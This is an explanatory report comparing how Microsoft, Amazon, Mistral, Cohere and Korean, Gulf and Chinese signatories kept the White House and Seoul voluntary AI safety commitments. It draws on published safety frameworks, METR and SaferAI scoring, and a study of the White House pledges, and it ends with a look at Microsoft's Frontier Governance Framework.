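# The AI Safety Commitment Records of Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Cohere and the Korean, Gulf and Chinese Signatories

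## What the companies promised at the White House and in Seoul

In 2023 and 2024, most of the large developers of artificial intelligence made voluntary safety promises to governments. Sixteen companies made the White House commitments to the US government, starting in July 2023. The United Kingdom and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, and twenty companies had joined them by February 2025. Both sets of commitments are mainly about frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, though each document sets that threshold differently.

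OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have had most of the public attention since then. The other signatories include Microsoft and Amazon, Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI in China. The public record on these companies is thinner, perhaps because they kept their promises, because they promised little that anyone could break, or because nobody checked. A breach is conduct that contradicts a specific promise in force at the time, so the assessment starts with the wording of the promises. A harmful product or careless practice that no promise covered is not a breach.

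### Who signed, and when

The law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) lists the seven companies in the first White House round. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) names the eight in the second, and its *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) records Apple's signature the next summer. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the sixteen original Seoul signatories. The government added more names to its page on 7 February 2025, and the regulatory news service MLex (2025) identified the four newcomers.

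| Date | Promises | Companies joining |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | White House | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| 12 September 2023 | White House | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, TII, xAI, Zhipu |
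| 26 July 2024 | White House | Apple |
| 7 February 2025 | Seoul | 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia |

Of the less-watched companies named above, only Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere made the White House commitments, so it would be unfair to accuse Mistral or Zhipu of breaking them.

### The eight White House commitments

The July 2023 text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight numbered promises. In paraphrase, the companies undertook to:

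1. Test models by red teaming, which means trying to make a model behave harmfully, with outside experts as well as staff. The areas to cover include biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, the use of tools and physical systems, self-copying, and bias.
2. Share information with governments and each other about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, through a forum that they set up or join.
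3. Protect unreleased model weights (the trained parameters that make a model what it is) against hackers and insiders.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws, for instance through bounties or prizes.
5. Help people recognise AI-made sound and images, through watermarks or data on where the content came from, and offer tools for checking it.
6. Publish a report with every significant new model, covering its capabilities, its limits, its proper uses, the safety tests and the results of adversarial testing.
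7. Give priority to research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Develop frontier systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of these commitments are much easier for an outsider to check than others. The sixth should produce a document, usually a model card, which is the paper developers publish with a model on its uses, limits and test results. An outsider can check whether the card exists and includes the safety tests. The fourth is nearly as easy to check, because a bounty programme has to be public to work. It is hard to imagine what would breach the seventh or eighth, short of a company closing down its research. The third concerns internal security, and an outsider would probably learn of a failure only after a theft.

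The weapons item in the first promise concerns what specialists call uplift, the extra ability a model gives someone to do harm compared with the tools they already have. Safety documents usually cover this under the heading CBRN, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although the 2023 list does not mention nuclear ones. The third promise protects only "proprietary and unreleased" weights. A company therefore does not break it by publishing an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, even though the company can no longer withdraw the model or enforce safeguards on the copies.

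Cohere signed the White House's September text, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which is somewhat softer than the July version. The companies still promise to red-team for weapons, cyberattacks and the other listed risks, but now "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Red teaming and information sharing are also now subject to privacy law and contractual obligations, and a new sentence in the preamble recognises that different companies have different responsibilities. A developer that sells text tools to businesses could use any of these changes to justify a narrower set of tests than the July signatories promised.

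### Which models the White House text covers

Both versions contain a clause limiting which models some commitments cover. In the July text, commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Titan was Amazon's model, so Amazon's best released system fell outside the promises about models on the day the company signed.

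The limit applies to only some of the promises. The detailed wording on red teaming, weight security, bounties, watermarks and public reports refers to models or systems "in scope" or "within scope", but the promises on information sharing, societal research and beneficial uses have no such phrase. The limit therefore applies to the promises an outsider could check most easily, and not to those that are hardest to break.

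The meaning of "current" is unclear. If it means July 2023, any later model that beats GPT-4 is in scope, which now includes many ordinary releases. If the frontier moves with time, only a model that beats everything else on the market is in scope, and a company that always trails the leader would never have to produce a report. The list of named models favours the fixed reading, though the "e.g." before it leaves some room for the other. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used GPT-4 as the threshold when it annotated the announcement, noting that systems no more capable than GPT-4 were not covered (CNAS, 2023).

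In Cohere's version, the commitments instead apply to models more powerful than the most advanced one the signing company itself had produced. This rule is stricter for a smaller developer, because a new Cohere flagship would be covered even if OpenAI had a stronger model. A small or specialised model less powerful than Cohere's own best would still be exempt.

None of this was prominent in what the public heard. The White House announcement of the September round described testing of the companies' "AI systems before their release" and did not mention a scope limit. Anyone who judges the companies by that press release will find more breaches than someone who uses the text they agreed to.

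### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul text begins by restating the White House list. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the copy held by the online AI policy archive AGORA, the signatories "affirm their commitment to implement current best practices" and list eight items that match the eight White House commitments almost one for one. Mistral, Naver, Samsung, G42, TII and the Chinese companies, which had not signed in Washington, thus made shorter, less detailed versions of the American promises. For example, they promise to report publicly on capabilities and limitations, but the Seoul text, unlike the White House one, doesn't call for a report with each significant release or list what a report should contain.

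The Seoul commitments added the safety framework, a published document in which a company explains how it will find, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models. It was due "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", which took place in Paris in February 2025. This is the easiest promise in either text to check, because it requires a specific document by a set date. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI signed only the week before that summit, and the 2024 text sets no separate deadline for latecomers, so it would be harsh to judge their lateness by the same standard as the others'.

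Eight numbered paragraphs set out what companies should do and, by implication, what a framework should contain. Companies will assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They will set thresholds at which a severe risk, unless adequately mitigated, would be intolerable. In practice, many developers write these as capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards or stop. Companies should explain how they chose each threshold and give concrete examples, and it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed it. They will also describe the safeguards meant to keep risk below the threshold and the procedure they will follow if a model reaches it.

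The strongest commitment is in the fourth paragraph, where signatories promise, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the thresholds. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed this in the UK government's announcement as a commitment to halt dangerous models, but added that regulation would have to accompany it.

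The company makes every judgement that determines how much the halting promise binds it. It sets the threshold, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", measures the model, and decides whether the safeguards are enough. A company that sets its threshold very high, or never tests for the relevant ability, can keep releasing models without contradicting anything it signed. It may also revise its approach later if it publishes the change and the reasons. To show a breach, an outsider would need a threshold precise enough to test against and evidence that the company released a model that its own assessment had placed above that threshold.

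Such evidence may well stay private. Companies promise to make this information public except where disclosure would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company makes that judgment itself, too. It should still share the withheld details with trusted actors such as its home government, again "as appropriate". In the last paragraph of the commitments, companies promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their risks and their adherence to the framework. Read literally, this promise would allow a company to comply by stating that no outsiders take part.

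The text also covers only frontier models, which it defines as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed "the most advanced models". Whether a company with weaker models had to publish a framework is therefore debatable. The UK government apparently thought so, since it announced that the companies "will each publish safety frameworks" where they had not already done so.

The companies' statements that day stressed different things. Kiril Evtimov of G42 spoke of "committing to rigorous safety frameworks". Aidan Gomez of Cohere emphasized misinformation, data security and bias, and the risks "most likely to create problems". Najwa Aaraj of TII repeated the institute's commitment to open-source its language models, which is in slight tension with a promise that may require withholding a model. The release has no statement from Mistral, Naver or Samsung.

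### Nobody was appointed to check

Neither text names an inspector or a penalty. On the day of the first White House announcement, Fortune (2023) reported that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight but gave no detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The Seoul text relies on the companies' internal governance and on whatever they decide to publish. When journalists asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, it replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The same article cited a Politico report that three of the four developers that had agreed at the earlier Bletchley summit to open their models for testing before release had not yet done so. That was a different promise, but it shows that little happened when companies did not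 keep one.

FedScoop, a trade publication on government technology, made the clearest attempt to ask the White House signatories where they stood. Its article *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that its journalists contacted all sixteen companies while Donald Trump was president-elect. Inflection AI, Scale AI and Nvidia answered that their commitments stood. Microsoft and Anthropic declined to comment. Amazon's representative wrote of "continued collaboration with policymakers" and of "necessary safeguards", without mentioning the commitments. OpenAI, IBM and Salesforce gave similarly general answers. The article reports no answer from Cohere, Google, Meta, Apple, Adobe, Palantir or Stability.

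Silence is weak evidence here, because a company may avoid a question about an incoming president for reasons unrelated to safety. Still, only three of the sixteen companies plainly said yes on the record. FedScoop also quoted Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute, who thought the promises too broad to be "game-changing", and noted that many of them covered work the firms would probably have done anyway. If so, a company could comply in full without doing anything differently.

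### Laws that now require similar documents

Since the Seoul summit, legislators have made parts of these promises legal requirements. The laws mostly classify developers by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, which is a rough proxy for the model's capability.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, whatever the provider's revenue, and the provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can show compliance by signing a voluntary Code of Practice with chapters on transparency, copyright,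 and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter calls for a framework, which signatories send to the EU's AI Office but need not publish in full. When the Commission released its list of signatories in August 2025, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere had signed the whole code. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, Meta had refused to sign, and the Korean, Gulf and Chinese companies were not on the list. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act if it offers its models in Europe.

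California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is closer to the Seoul commitments. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework, which the Seoul text did not penalize. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

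It is unclear whether these laws end the older promises. Under both White House texts, the companies intended their commitments to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force, but the texts do not specify whose regulations count. A California law on frameworks and incident reports overlaps with perhaps half of the eight items and does not cover bug bounties or cancer research, so it seems more natural to treat the commitments as still in effect. A company would nonetheless have some basis for arguing that they have lapsed.

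### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed a newer American pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. In the one-page accord, they agreed to internal controls on their models, an internal team to verify those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. The accord is not legally enforceable, and Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that it had no penalties or timeline.

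Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed. The coverage doesn't explain why. The external auditor is the most important part because neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul text required companies to let an outsider check their compliance, and Microsoft and Amazon, the two largest of the less-watched companies, have not taken on that duty.

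The White House announced some deadlines later, after a meeting on 3 December 2026. The signatories would form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and would aim to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027, as Reuters reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The same six companies attended, with SpaceX listed in place of xAI, so there is no sign that Microsoft, Amazon or any other company had joined by then.

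## Who published a safety framework and how outsiders scored it

No government appointed an inspector, so outsiders have had to check the promises themselves, mostly from what the companies publish. They have to turn each promise into a question they can answer from documents. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Cohere manages severe risks well, for example, but they can check whether it published a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. Deciding whether a framework contains what the Seoul text specifies is harder, and deciding how firmly it binds the company is harder still.

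### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a public index of safety frameworks called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025, the index listed twelve published frameworks and six signatories that had not published one. METR described IBM and Samsung separately because each had published something related.

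| Company | Signed | Document | First published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2024 | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 |
| Google | May 2024 | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 |
| Naver | May 2024 | AI Safety Framework | 2024 |
| Magic | February 2025 | AGI Readiness Policy | 2024 |
| Meta | May 2024 | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 |
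| G42 | May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | February 2025 |
| Cohere | May 2024 | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 |
| Microsoft | May 2024 | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 |
| Amazon | May 2024 | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 |
| xAI | May 2024 | Risk Management Framework | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (final) |
| Nvidia | February 2025 | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By December 2025 |
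| IBM | May 2024 | Summary of existing governance practices | By mid-2025 |
| Samsung | May 2024 | On-device AI Safety Framework | By mid-2025 |
| Inflection AI | May 2024 | None | |
| Mistral | May 2024 | None | |
| TII | May 2024 | None | |
| Zhipu | May 2024 | None | |
| 01.AI | February 2025 | None | |
| MiniMax | February 2025 | None | |

The deadline was 10 February 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Ten of the sixteen original signatories had at least a draft framework by the end of that month. Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 all published theirs in February, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The promise probably led some of these companies to write a framework, or at least to publish it sooner. This is weak evidence against the view that the companies only promised what they would have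 done anyway.

xAI had only a draft in February, and its final version came six months late. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test that month and concluded that most of the sixteen, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had failed at least part of the promise. Meta had published a framework, so a company could pass the simple test and still fail the strict one.

Nvidia is the only signatory that visibly moved from the list of companies without a published safety framework to the list of those with one. METR counted it among the companies without one in an earlier copy of its index, from the months when xAI's framework was still a draft. Magic, which signed in the same week as Nvidia, had published its policy the year before.

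Inflection, Mistral, TII and Zhipu had almost nine months to write a framework but missed the deadline, and they still had none ten months later. This is about as close to a clear breach as the public record gets, because the companies had promised a specific document by a specific date and somebody checked for it. Their best defence is that their models fell short of the frontier, but a company that thought this exempted it could have said so in a paragraph. 01.AI and MiniMax can also say that they signed late, though that excuse had become weak by the end of 2025.

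As of early 2026, the same six companies had still published no framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The study, written for the non-profit SaferAI and revised after February 2026, would not include a framework published later that year.

The better-documented changes of 2026 came from companies that already had frameworks and received the most public attention. By November, METR listed version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the fifth version since February. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recorded fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as American and European legal deadlines approached. It also found that some of these frameworks lacked numerical thresholds or genuinely independent audits. In the last full count, six signatories still had no framework.

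### IBM and Samsung

IBM is the hardest case to classify. According to METR, it summarised its existing AI governance practices but did not publish a safety framework for severe risks. Stelling and colleagues left IBM out of both their group of twelve companies with frameworks and their group of six without.

On METR's description, IBM did not keep its promise to publish a framework, though it gave the public more to read than Mistral or Zhipu did. IBM's summary of its existing practices partly meets the Seoul text's request that companies explain how they govern AI. But the text also calls for risk thresholds and a procedure to follow when a model reaches one, and a summary of existing practices would include these only if IBM already had them. IBM could also use the argument about frontier models, but it would have the same weakness.

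Samsung's document has a more promising title, but it concerns on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or another appliance instead of in a data centre. These models have to be small, so they are the least likely part of a company's work to reach the frontier. A checker who looked only for the words "AI Safety Framework" would give Samsung a pass, but the document may not cover the models that the Seoul commitments are about.

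### Which frameworks contain what the Seoul text asks for

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers much of the comparison between what companies promised and what their frameworks contain. It records which of nine elements appear in each of the twelve frameworks. The results for the five less-watched companies with frameworks are below.

| Element | Microsoft | Amazon | G42 | Naver | Cohere |
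|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Security for model weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safeguards on deployed models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conditions for halting development | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
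| Timing or frequency of tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accountability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A process for updates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Microsoft's and G42's frameworks have all nine elements, Amazon's has eight, Naver's five and Cohere's four. The rows on thresholds and halting matter most because they cover the core of what the companies signed in Seoul. Cohere published its framework on time, but METR found no capability thresholds in it and no conditions for halting deployment or development. Naver's framework has a condition for halting deployment but no capability threshold of the kind METR looked for. In Amazon's framework, METR found conditions for halting deployment but not development, and the Seoul promise covers both.

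This is open to some dispute because the Seoul text refers to risk thresholds, which a company might set without defining capability levels. Cohere could say that it judges risk by how customers use its models. But under the text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed the threshold, and an outsider would struggle to do that with a framework that has no stopping condition.

A "yes" in the table requires little, because METR counts stated intentions. METR also warns that listing a framework does not endorse its substance. All twelve frameworks have the accountability element, for example, but SaferAI's researchers found no commitment to internal audit in seven of them. Their study gives more detail on how much each company promised, rather than just whether it mentioned the subject.

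### SaferAI's scores for the twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four headings that count equally towards the total:

- Risk identification is about how the company finds risks, including new ones, and works out how they could lead to harm.
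- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and what measurements would show that a model has gone too far.
- Risk treatment means the safeguards, such as security for the weights and limits on misuse, along with checks that they keep working.
- Risk governance concerns who decides, who can object, who audits and what the company tells outsiders.

Frameworks get one of seven scores on each criterion. A framework scores 0% if it never mentions the subject, 10% if it only acknowledges it, 25% for limited information, 50% for moderate detail with important gaps, 75% for substantial detail with minor gaps, 90% for comprehensive treatment, and 100% for exemplary treatment. Phrases such as "we may consider" score lower than "we will".

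The internal audit criterion shows how the researchers turned a framework's wording into a score. Microsoft describes its framework as "subject to Microsoft's broader corporate governance procedures, including independent internal audit". This commits the company to an existing, independent audit function, which is more than most competitors offered. But it leaves unclear whether the auditors would examine the AI risks and safeguards themselves or only whether staff followed the procedure. The researchers therefore gave Microsoft 50%, the highest score any company received on this criterion. G42 promised independent internal audits to verify compliance with its policy, but got 25% because the researchers distinguished complying with a policy from having one that works. Amazon, Naver and Cohere got 0%. The researchers also chose how much each score counts toward the governance result, which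 makes up a quarter of the total.

A reader could reasonably object that G42 made the more definite promise and should have scored at least as high as Microsoft. The researchers acknowledge that the line between 25% and 50% is not sharp, and they publish the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores so that others can disagree. Two of them split the criteria between them for the initial scoring, and two more reviewed the results for consistency.

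These are the full results:

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
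| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

Cohere's 8% is its score against a deliberately aspirational benchmark, not the share of its promises that it kept. The Seoul text is much less demanding than a nuclear regulator would be. The last row of the table is a fairer standard. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so much of the shortfall comes from commitments that at least one competitor has already put in writing.

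G42 ranked third, but SaferAI helped write its framework, as the study discloses. Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, also led the earlier paper that the criteria come from. A company that took SaferAI's advice would naturally do well on SaferAI's criteria. G42's commitments still have substance, since it promises annual external audits and has a dedicated risk committee, and it scored 90% for each. But its lead over Microsoft and Amazon is weaker evidence than the gap between Amazon and Cohere, because SaferAI didn't help write either company's framework. Leaving G42 out would not change the overall median.

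On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Amazon, for example, scored highest on security for model weights. Naver scored near the top for specifying how often it will test, which is every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leading developers may have something to learn from the others, or that companies further from the frontier may make ambitious promises more readily because they expect less pressure to carry them out. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations, and the difference matters a great deal when judging G42 or Naver.

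The study also supports one explanation for the lack of reported breaches, which is that many companies promised little that they could break. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, usually because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. Most of the frameworks also hedge their promises to pause, and eight of the twelve scored 25% or less for a policy to stop development when safeguards fall short. None commits the company to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. California's SB 53 may make this worse, because it penalises companies for violating their own frameworks, and vague frameworks are hard to violate.

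The researchers scored only the written frameworks, not model cards, research papers or internal practice. A company would therefore score well for an impressive framework even if it ignored it, while a careful company with a thin framework would score badly. As an example of a company not following its framework, the study cites xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card despite having committed to share evaluation results. The scores also don't show whether a company's thresholds are sensible or too high to catch anything.

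The scores are also out of date for at least one company. They cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but version 3, from February 2026, removed the promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic explained that change at length in public, whereas xAI and Google DeepMind weakened parts of their frameworks during the study without a clear justification.

### Scores on the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest check of the White House commitments. It breaks the eight promises into 30 indicators, each tied to a passage of the original text, and scores all sixteen companies on every one. A company gets one point if its own public documents provide enough evidence and zero if they don't. For the promise on reporting flaws, the two indicators are whether the company set up bounties, contests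 or prizes for finding weaknesses in its AI, and whether its existing bug bounty programme covers AI systems. Salesforce claimed credit for its bug bounty programme but got no point because it did not specify that the programme included its AI.

Two of the researchers independently scored each indicator using the same evidence and rubric, and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or about 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. They attributed much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording, which also makes it hard for a company to be certain what it agreed to do.

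The average company scored 52% in the version of the study that Wang and colleagues published in October 2025. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%. Three of the less-watched companies signed these commitments, and their results were as follows:

| Commitment | Microsoft | Amazon | Cohere | Average of all sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | 33% | 33% | 33% | 35% |
| Information sharing | 75% | 75% | 25% | 53% |
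| Model weight security | 67% | 33% | 0% | 17% |
| Reporting of flaws by outsiders | 100% | 50% | 0% | 34% |
| Watermarks and provenance | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Public reporting | 71% | 86% | 71% | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 75% | 75% | 50% | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 67% | 33% | 0% | 35% |
| All 30 indicators | 73% | 67% | 43% | 52% |

Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere each got one point for red teaming, Microsoft and Amazon for testing by their own staff and Cohere for using outsiders. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their tests covered all the risks on the White House list. Of the first three companies, only Amazon publicly disclosed its safety evaluations, and only Microsoft publicly reported on adversarial testing.

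Cohere's 43% probably overstates its performance. Its models produce text, so it has no sound or images to watermark, and the researchers gave companies in that position full marks for watermarking. If those four points were left out of both its score and the maximum, Cohere would have 9 out of 26, or 35%.

The researchers were most critical of the results on weight security, where eleven of the sixteen companies, including Cohere, scored zero. The paper's figures contain an error, however. The abstract gives an average of 17%, but a chart shows 23%. The entire difference comes from Palantir, which has a perfect score in the chart and zero in the text. The error doesn't affect the scores for Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere.

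A zero here is also unusually weak evidence of bad practice. Companies have a good reason not to describe their defences in detail, and only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required them to publish what they had done. The researchers accept this, but point out that each security indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably reveal something without helping a thief. Cohere seems to have given the public no basis for believing it had kept this promise, but that is far from showing that it broke it.

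Timing and scope also limit the study. It counted only evidence collected by 31 December 2024, so the frameworks that Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere published in February 2025 did not count toward their scores. The researchers also scored each company's flagship model whether or not it was powerful enough for the commitments to apply. Because the July 2023 text limits which models the commitments cover, Amazon could argue that it lost some points over models it never made promises about.

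Wang and colleagues' scores are far higher than SaferAI's. They give Microsoft 73%, while SaferAI gives it 18%. The gap comes mostly from the methods. Wang and colleagues measure companies against the text of the White House commitments and award a full point once the evidence is sufficient. SaferAI's researchers grade the depth of each commitment against the practices of much older industries. Both studies put Microsoft and Amazon well ahead of Cohere, and that agreement is more informative than either percentage.

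### Why early signatories and Forum members did better

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% on the White House rubric, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months made much difference, because both groups had more than 15 months before evidence collection ended. They suggest that the commitments already fitted the first group's business better.

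Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, separates high scorers from low scorers more cleanly than signing date does. Its six members at the time, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta, took the top six places with an average of 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The two patterns largely overlap, because all six members were also July signatories. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the Forum, scored 37%, below the September average. This is only one company, but its score suggests that signing early did little by itself.

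Some of the Forum's advantage comes from the rubric itself. One indicator is for belonging to a body that shares information about risks, and the researchers awarded it largely for Forum membership. But this indicator is worth only about three percentage points, out of a gap of more than thirty. The Forum has also published technical reports meant partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments, which may have made it easier for members to produce the right documents.

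The kind of company probably matters more. The Forum's members build large general-purpose models, and the commitments seem written for such companies. Several September signatories mainly build products on other companies' models, so it makes little sense to ask how they protect weights they don't have. This doesn't excuse Cohere, which trains its own models. Cohere scored seven points lower than Amazon out of a possible thirty. Two of those seven points were for sharing information with other companies, and Forum membership all but guaranteed one of the two.

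## Microsoft's framework, its reviews before release and its own models

Microsoft did fairly well in both studies, but both graded what the company had put in writing. After years of relying on OpenAI's models, Microsoft has begun to release large models from its own division, Microsoft AI, so outsiders can now compare its promises with what it published about a particular model.

### How the framework works

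Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company traces to the Seoul commitments, tracks five dangerous capabilities. The original version covered help with CBRN weapons, help with cyberattacks, and advanced autonomy, meaning the ability to do expert-level work, including AI research, without supervision. The February 2026 revision added loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a deployed model, and harmful manipulation of people's behaviour or beliefs at scale.

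A model enters the process if it falls under the frontier-model rules of laws such as the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The framework also covers models that Microsoft fine-tunes (trains further for some purpose) using more than a third of the compute that went into training the original.

Microsoft first screens a model with what it calls a leading indicator assessment. It runs benchmarks, or standard tests, of six broad abilities: general reasoning, science and mathematics, reasoning over long texts, spatial understanding, planning and tool use, and software engineering. The idea is that a model weak in all six is unlikely to be much use to someone building a weapon. Each benchmark has to be hard enough that the best models typically score below 70%. Microsoft screens a model during and after pre-training, after the later stages of training, before deployment,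 and then at least every six months. It intends to test for the dangerous abilities more directly as evaluations improve.

Any model that shows "frontier capabilities" in the screening goes on to a deeper assessment. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) defined this phrase in a footnote as a significant jump beyond the best existing performance in one general ability, or better-than-frontier performance in most of them. The 2026 version keeps the phrase but drops the definition, and the change log doesn't mention the removal. The old definition was demanding, since a model that only matched the leaders would not have met it. But without a definition, an outsider has no basis for disputing Microsoft's decision that a model needs no further testing.

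In the deeper assessment, testers try to draw out everything the model can do, for example by fine-tuning it for the dangerous task or connecting it to tools. They should assume they have the same resources as the attackers they have in mind. Experts independent of the development team decide when to involve outside evaluators, who sometimes get access to the model and sometimes only review Microsoft's tests. Microsoft may also consider how much the model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models. The same model could therefore get a lower rating a year later if competitors had released something similar.

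The result is a rating of Low, Medium, High or Critical for each capability. These are the two upper levels, in paraphrase:

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Meaningful uplift to an expert with doctoral-level training in developing and delivering a novel threat, or to someone with a general science education in developing and delivering a known one | Meaningful uplift to an expert in developing a highly dangerous novel threat, or much lower barriers for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known one |
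| Cyberattacks | Meaningful uplift to an attacker of low to medium skill in carrying out highly disruptive or destructive attacks, for instance through chains of previously unknown flaws | Meaningful uplift to a low-skilled attacker in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, or novel and effective strategies against hardened targets for a well-resourced expert |
| Advanced autonomy | Completes a range of general tasks worth several days of human work and recovers from complex errors, or does the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level | Fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the human labour cost, with a major acceleration |

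Microsoft defends these qualitative thresholds as flexible while the science is young. The autonomy levels are the easiest to test, because they refer to amounts of human work. The others depend on words like "meaningful", and the two cyber levels overlap so much that evaluators could easily disagree about which one a model had reached. Both High and Critical ratings call for further review and safeguards before release, so the distinction mainly affects how tightly Microsoft guards the weights.

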